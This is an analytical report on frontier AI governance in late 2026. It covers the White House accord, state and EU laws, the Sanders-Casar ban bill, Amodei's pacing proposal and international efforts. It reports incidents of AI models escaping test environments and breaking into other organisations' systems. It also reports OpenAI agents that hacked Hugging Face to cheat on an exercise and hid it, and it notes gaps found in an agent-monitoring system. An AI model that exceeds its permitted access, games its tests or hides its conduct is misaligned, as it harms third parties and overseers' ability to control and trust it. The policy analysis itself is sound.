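The agreement that President Trump reached with the AI industry in autumn 2026 takes no share of any company, whereas Senator Sanders's bill would take half of every large one. On September 29 the leaders of six companies promised to check their own models more carefully, but no official gained any power to overrule them. The binding rules on frontier AI come from three US states and the European Union. They require companies to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but only the European rules let an authority take a model off the market.

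### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named for Trump's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These companies are the five leading US developers. The sixth signatory was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of them their chips.

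Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a company should set up if it trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems they were not meant to enter.
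2. A separate internal team tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

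Incidents at three AI companies clearly prompted the wording about computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke into anyone else's systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

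The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other because their businesses are at stake. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text does say that lawmakers might eventually have good reason to make the steps compulsory. The signatories already disagree about how much progress they have made. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

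Several companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The board committee may be the most useful addition. If OpenAI's executives did ignore warnings from their own staff, a committee of independent directors would have given staff another way to reach people who can overrule a chief executive. But the committee still belongs to the company, and the auditor, who reports to the committee, has no control by the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues set. If the auditor found a dangerous flaw, the directors could decide to accept it, and the company could release the model the next day without breaking the accord.

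The promises are voluntary, but they may still have a little legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises, arguing that this deceived customers. It could try the same against a developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one. Such a case would punish only the false claim, so a developer could avoid one by claiming less.

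### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and others.

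Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who signed the Anthropic ban, and Scott Bessent, who led the Treasury's response to Mythos, are also members. The officials behind the government's two confrontations with Anthropic therefore now help run the government's general AI policy.

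The Force must plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to its charter, quoted in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Its first product is a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches and recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing powers.

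So the Force only advises, and it has no penalty for a company that drops its auditor. The phrase about existing powers still matters, because Commerce used an existing power to shut down Fable 5. A report listing every old statute that an agency could stretch to cover AI might change more than the accord does. Clayton seems unlikely to use such a report to slow companies down. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September.

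### What the state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. It was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, those are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

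A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Lawmakers made the company's own promises enforceable without specifying how safe a model has to be, so a developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons.

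Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with mostly basic information such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The California Legislature's analysis also mentions a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing platform for researchers who can't afford their own.

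New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. They differ most on the deadline for reporting incidents. New York's is 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California.

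New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and write more detailed rules. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a statement with the department that identifies them and, if they are privately held, their owners. They also share the cost of administering these filings, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

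Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies from the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The third layer of the White House accord will then be compulsory for any large developer within Illinois's jurisdiction, whatever happens to the accord.

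### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it for regulators and for the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations count as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Their developers must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Most large developers signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025, though Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

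| | White House accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Every general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
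| Incident reports | None to the government | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Promised | Not required | Not required | Not required every year, but regulators can evaluate a model |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an authority stop a release? | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

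The American fines are small. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 works out to $1 million every ten or eleven minutes. New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to file the required statement as $1,000 a day, so a large developer that skipped the filing for a year would owe $365,000. In Europe, a company with $100 billion in worldwide revenue could owe $3 billion.

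Companies will probably comply with the state laws anyway, since publicity about a violation would hurt them more than the fine. The laws also produce evidence. If a model causes a disaster, a court can compare what the developer did with what it had promised, and employees who foresaw the problem can say so with less fear of losing their jobs.

### Which authority can stop a model

Under these three laws, no state official can order a developer to cancel a training run or hold back a finished model. New York came closest with the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule along with the larger fines. The statement that developers must now file in advance is a little like a license application, but the department doesn't have to approve anything.

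The European Commission does have such a power. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself, tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk and, if necessary, have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces the 3% fine. This would pass the stricter test for soft nationalization, because an official would decide on release instead of the company. But it would do so only in Europe. An American developer could withdraw its model there and keep selling it everywhere else, and the Commission has no comparable power to halt a training run in Texas.

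US laws written for frontier AI let companies decide whether to release their models. The only official who has stopped a frontier release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, used an export rule written for other purposes. Full compliance with SB 53 therefore does not protect a developer from another order like the one on Fable 5.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The companies would prefer a single set of rules, and the Trump administration would rather states didn't regulate AI at all. Congress has the clearest power to override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to reduce their federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New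 York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act within days.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that to do that the administration would still need further agency action or a court ruling, for instance that a state was obstructing interstate commerce. It advises companies to assume that the California and New York rules apply in full, and those rules were still in force at the start of December 2026. New York had opened registration for developers by November, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed its law seven months after the order. So the threat to sue has not stopped large states from legislating, although it may have helped keep their laws modest.

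A federal statute remains the more serious threat to the state laws. If Congress followed the accord's suggestion and made its four layers law, the companies would very likely ask it to bar states from going further. The public could gain or lose, depending on the details. Compulsory audits in every state would be stricter than anything California requires today, but a federal law without incident reports would be weaker than New York's, which requires them within 72 hours. New York has prepared for a milder outcome. Its new office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk.

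### The case for leaving development to companies

Adam Thierer makes the general case against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or business will work, so a country does better when many firms try different ones and investors abandon the failures. If the state owned or directed the developers, officials would have to pick the approach, and they would tend to protect whatever they had picked. Thierer notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, and a central planner in 2018 would have been very unlikely to choose them.

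The economist Carl Benedikt Frey finds some support for this in Soviet history. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that Soviet planners could run standardized industries but failed when technology was uncertain, because they had nothing to compare a factory's performance with. Frontier AI is also uncertain. With five developers, anyone can see when one falls behind, but a single state laboratory might be years behind what was possible without anyone noticing.

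Thierer's second argument is that when a company's profits depend on officials, it puts its effort into pleasing them, and the officials come to feel responsible for the health of the companies they supervise. His strongest support comes from Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so completely that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he worked with Congress to do so.

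He also thinks competing models protect speech, because people can switch if one of them distorts the news, and he worries that government control would remove that protection. He thinks the United States leads in AI because of private investment and would lose that lead by copying China's methods.

The argument about discovery is strong, but it mainly counts against state ownership and state choice of technology. Thierer himself accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. The airline example is also compatible with regulation, because Congress freed routes and fares but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. Airlines compete hard even though they still can't fly a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it.

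Power over AI is less dispersed than Thierer suggests. He contrasts a small circle of regulators with "thousands of entrepreneurs", but while thousands of firms build applications, only a handful train frontier models. Frey sees both concentration in big technology companies and centralization by the state as dangers. Having five developers is much better than having one, and they compete fiercely on price and quality. But five is still very few, and all of them signed the same accord on the same afternoon.

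### The record of state ownership

A second R Street essay, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, presents three European companies as evidence that even a partial state stake does harm:

- Germany kept a large share of Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it in 1996. The company protected its old copper network instead of building faster broadband, and Germany fell behind Scandinavia.
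- European governments created Airbus in the 1970s. When production of its A380 airliner ran more than two years late in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs.
- France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, so that it could defeat the board's proposal to give every share one vote and keep its own double votes.

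The essay also describes how the Trump administration recently used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

The Renault and US Steel cases show convincingly that a government will use shares for political ends when it has the votes. The claim about stagnation is weaker. During the same years, Norway's government owned most of its national telephone company, Telenor, and Sweden's was the largest shareholder in Telia, so state ownership alone can't explain why Germany fell behind both countries. The essay also concedes that Airbus became the only serious rival to Boeing. Private investors in Europe had not built one.

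Governments have also done a great deal for new technology by funding it. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* describes a long history of government investment in breakthroughs, from nuclear energy to the internet. That history supports public funding of research more than public management of a commercial product, and the United States has usually separated the two. It may have little bearing on frontier AI in either case, because governments were most useful where private investors saw no profit, and investors are now putting more into AI than any government could.

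### Companies as judges of their own risks

The first reply to Thierer is that a company can't neutrally judge a risk it profits from. In September Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The two statements are consistent, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making the first. But most of the people harmed by such a catastrophe would own no shares, so a company that weighs only its investors' gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would.

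Basu reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", an unusually direct sign of this pressure. He evidently thinks public shareholders would make caution harder. But private investors also expect a return, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

Competition makes the problem worse. The leaders of the largest laboratories said in September that none of them could slow down alone. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. The accord adds checks inside each company but does nothing about the race, and each company remains free to decide how long to wait for the results. Thierer values this rivalry because it produces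 better models, but it also puts a company that stops to examine its models at a disadvantage.

Competition has some safety benefits. A business customer can leave a developer whose models misbehave, and rivals have a strong incentive to publicize one another's failures. This pressure works for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data, but it works badly for the risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on, which are rare disasters that no customer has experienced yet.

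### Technical capacity and the right to decide

Even a company that judged risks perfectly would face the objection that nobody chose it to decide for everyone else. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how developers come to seem entitled to make such decisions. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet and then predicts the future. He presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. He acknowledges risks without letting them change his conclusion. Finally, he describes a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like his, while hardly mentioning that his company is a business.

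A government that promoted nuclear power in the 1950s made similar promises, but voters could remove it. Barkett argues that OpenAI and Anthropic draw their authority from technical skill and capital, neither of which gives the public a way to hold them to account. Knowing how to build a model qualifies a company to say what the model can do, but it doesn't settle how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits, which is a question of values.

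Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that a study of rhetoric can't show whether readers were persuaded. Anthropic also later asked Congress for a law that would let the government block its releases, which fits the theory badly because a company trying to make its own authority look natural would not do that. The accord fits the theory much better. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted its principles, and the president signed it after they did.

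Elected officials have a mandate that companies lack, but the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak suggested that a mandate doesn't give them the knowledge they need. Barkett argues that even the developers are unsure what their next system will be able to do, so a public debate about costs and benefits may have few facts to go on. Any outside body making such decisions will need the test results before the company decides. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require this, since a developer may publish its transparency report on the day the model goes on sale.

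## Bans, enforced waits and international agreements

State laws in the US let a company train any model it wants, as long as it publishes a safety plan and reports serious incidents. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would ban some training or make developers wait before continuing, regardless of who owns the developer. Deciding whether training can go ahead is the power American companies hold most completely, so such a law would reduce their control more than a small public shareholding or a release review would.

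### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. They cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

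The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. A system would count if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from early September, also covered systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under either wording, much of what Karnofsky calls transformative AI would be illegal to build in the United States, so nobody there would control it.

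The ban also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mention these:

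- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

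The charter system would meet the stricter test for soft nationalization, because officials would make the final decisions on training and release. It resembles the licensing of reactors after 1954, except that the Atomic Energy Commission already existed when Congress gave it that job. The charter system would need a new department, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly a president could set one up. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by failing to staff the department.

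### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason argues that it would, and its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release. The release said that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

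Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause a small program that reads X-rays, which is far below 10^25 operations and has none of the traits, but that doesn't answer the objection about leading models. The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to cover those models, since a law that exempted systems already capable of hacking would come too late. That position is coherent, but it means taking the leading AI products off the market, and the sponsors have mostly described the bill as a pause.

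The text would also make a charter to sell advanced AI of little use, because nobody could possess a system with even one precursor trait, and most useful frontier models probably have at least one. The word "possess" would seem to cover even people who had downloaded a capable open-weight model. Lawmakers could fix much of this by setting measurable thresholds for the traits, such as how much a model must speed up a research team before the ban applies.

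Some people who share the sponsors' worries still oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorse the ban, including the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

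The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and like Sanders's shareholding bill it lapses in January. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. A narrower bill would leave most AI products alone, but it would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that appears once in the September text without explanation.

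In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

### Pacing the Frontier

Casar's narrower target also worries many people inside the companies. AI systems are now integral to research at the leading developers, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University. Some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming. If it comes, each model could help build a better one, and progress might become too fast for anyone to test one model before the next was ready.

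On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reproduced the letter in his newsletter and lists signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers. They include chief scientists and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

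The letter asks for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them. That helps to explain why so many people signed, and why the letter alone doesn't commit their employers to anything. Still, senior people in an industry rarely ask the government for a way to restrain them. They may have done so partly for legal reasons. Rival companies that privately agreed to delay their products could be breaking competition law, so even companies that all wanted to slow down would have good reason to involve the government.

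### Amodei's plan for a wait

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause. His plan for frontier developers has five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. The government could block training that it judged too risky.
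5. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The White House accord already promises voluntary versions of the first two. The power to block training and the wait would both be new in American law. A company can use a model for its own research long before selling it, and the wait is aimed at this internal use. Release reviews miss it, including the one in the voluntary federal framework, which covers models that are nearly ready for release.

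If every model in a chain were much stronger than the one before, a 90-day wait would allow at most four new models a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. That would hardly affect a company that takes six months to build each generation, since its researchers could keep working with the old model in the meantime. But it would slow the company greatly if automated research cut that time to a few weeks. This is a sensible design, because the rule would restrict companies little now and more as the danger grew.

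The wait's effect depends heavily on how the law defines "much stronger". A developer could avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones, unless the law measured improvement since the last model that went through the wait. Sixty to ninety days may also be too short to find some problems. If evaluators did find a reason to stop, officials would need the blocking power to act on it.

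### Would the plan protect incumbents?

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry uses its regulator to its own advantage, usually to keep competitors out. There is some reason to suspect this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, and a company in first place can gain from a slower race. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call. When the heads of rival companies agree that competition should slow down, customers have reason to ask whether those companies would benefit.

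As designed, the plan would probably slow the leading developer more than new companies. The wait would apply to a developer with a much stronger model, which is usually the leader, giving competitors those weeks to catch up. A new company that hasn't reached the frontier would rarely trigger it. Testing and risk assessments cost money, but very little compared with a frontier developer's computing budget, so a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford them too.

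Sacks's charge is more convincing against the power to block training. Officials who relied on the existing companies for technical advice could come to treat every newcomer as an unnecessary risk. Open-weight developers would be especially vulnerable to a block, because nobody can withdraw their models if a test later reveals a danger. Blocking them might be justified in some cases, but it would also remove the cheapest competition to Anthropic and OpenAI.

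Congress could reduce this danger by making the blocking decision depend on published tests, giving rejected developers a quick appeal, and keeping company employees from writing the standards. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, as do investors who want no rules, but their interests don't show whether automated AI research is dangerous.

### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking a court order to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Their evidence includes the company leaders' warnings that AI could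 threaten humanity.

The main California statute, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, and one test that courts use weighs its harm against its usefulness. The leaders' warnings therefore matter a great deal to the case. Courts can usually admit a defendant's own statements as evidence, and a company that has told investors its product might be catastrophic will struggle to argue that the risk is imaginary.

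The plaintiffs probably won't win a halt. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and the worst harms they describe have not happened. An organization can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent resources countering the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on that basis. But California judges may decline a case that would require them to act as regulators. A judge who halted frontier development would have to define the frontier, supervise five companies' research and decide when the danger had passed.

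Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would bind only the five defendants. The case could still matter if it reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, because the plaintiffs would then have access to internal safety records. It could also lead executives to say less in public about the dangers of their models, which would leave everyone else less informed.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

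A law or treaty that limits training needs a way to catch cheating, and how hard that is depends on what the limit measures.

A ban on building data centers is the easiest kind to check, because inspectors or satellites could see violations. U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. But it would do nothing about existing data centers, where companies could keep training better models.

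Counting operations is harder. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, of which developers get perhaps 40% in practice, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, ten thousand chips could reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, could reach it in about four hours if it used them all at once. Ten thousand chips are only about one in every 1,700 in the world, so inspectors would have to track fairly small clusters as well as the largest ones.

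Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how governments might verify limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors would learn how much training took place without forcing a company to publish its model, which makes the scheme more acceptable to rivals.

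A fixed number of operations also becomes a worse measure of capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, about fifteen months from now, 10^25 operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 today. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a limit at that level would miss them.

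Limits based on what a model can do, like the precursor traits, avoid this problem but require inspectors to test the model itself. Amodei's wait is even harder to verify, because it limits what employees and AI agents do with a model inside the company, which satellites and chip counts can't detect. That is a strong reason for his third proposal, evaluators inside the companies, though even they would have trouble. METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, a major part of training (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI has since extended the system, but if a company can overlook part of its own training, a foreign inspector could too.

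Developing better verification tools would cost little. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that CAISI help lead a consortium on verification technology, and that the government give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together were spending about that much on capital every hour in 2026.

### The international efforts

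No international agreement limits the training of frontier AI. Three initiatives in November 2026 aimed to create some kind of common rules. Several American politicians want inspections like those used in nuclear arms control.

| Effort | Who has joined | What would bind them | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | A voluntary promise, with no deadlines or common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
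| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; Britain plans to seek it in 2027 | Probably a political commitment by G20 governments | Independent checks, with no method announced |
| UN framework | Nobody yet; the Secretary-General wants it within a year | Undecided; a treaty would bind the countries that ratified it | Independent oversight, with no method announced |
| Inspection agency | Nobody | A treaty | Inspections of data centers, chips and training records |

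The Paris Call, adopted on November 9, is the only one of the four with any members. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they are willing to make voluntary promises, at least to the US government. The shared alerts are the most useful part, because a developer that learned how a competitor's model had escaped from a test could check its own tests for the same weakness.

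The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the Manchester Compact on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, which gives Burnham a forum that includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, and the news site Forkast reports that every member endorsed the Carolina Principles in September. Those principles advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, so Burnham would have to persuade the same governments either that independent checks don't require a new regulator or that the advice they endorsed was wrong.

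UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on November 23 for a global framework for AI oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Technology executives were also urging the UN to act, according to a September report, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A UN framework would have more legitimacy than one from Paris because the UN includes nearly every country, but it would take longer to agree. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

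Proposals for an inspection agency are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is flawed, though its supporters seldom discuss this, because the nuclear agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build bombs, and the major nuclear powers accept only limited inspections at home. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because most frontier developers are there. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles is a closer precedent, since each superpower let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* records Casar calling for international agreements like those of the Cold War, and his bill would have the new department pursue them with the State Department.

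### The argument from the race with China

People on both sides of this debate cite the rivalry between the United States and China. In September, in the week of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is right, an American pause that China ignored would be disastrous. Marcus objects to a unilateral ban partly for this reason, and Casar says some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

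Supporters of limits reply that the rivalry makes an agreement necessary. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Stopping would be too risky for either country while the other might be continuing in secret, so each needs a way to check on the other.

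The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could control a superintelligence than about China. Trump assumes that the country that builds it first will be able to use it. Sanders thinks the builders are already losing control of weaker systems. If Sanders is right, the first country to succeed could lose as badly as the second, and both governments would be better off if neither tried. If Trump is right, a verified agreement might still appeal to whichever country expected to come second. The leader would have less reason to sign, and Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot".

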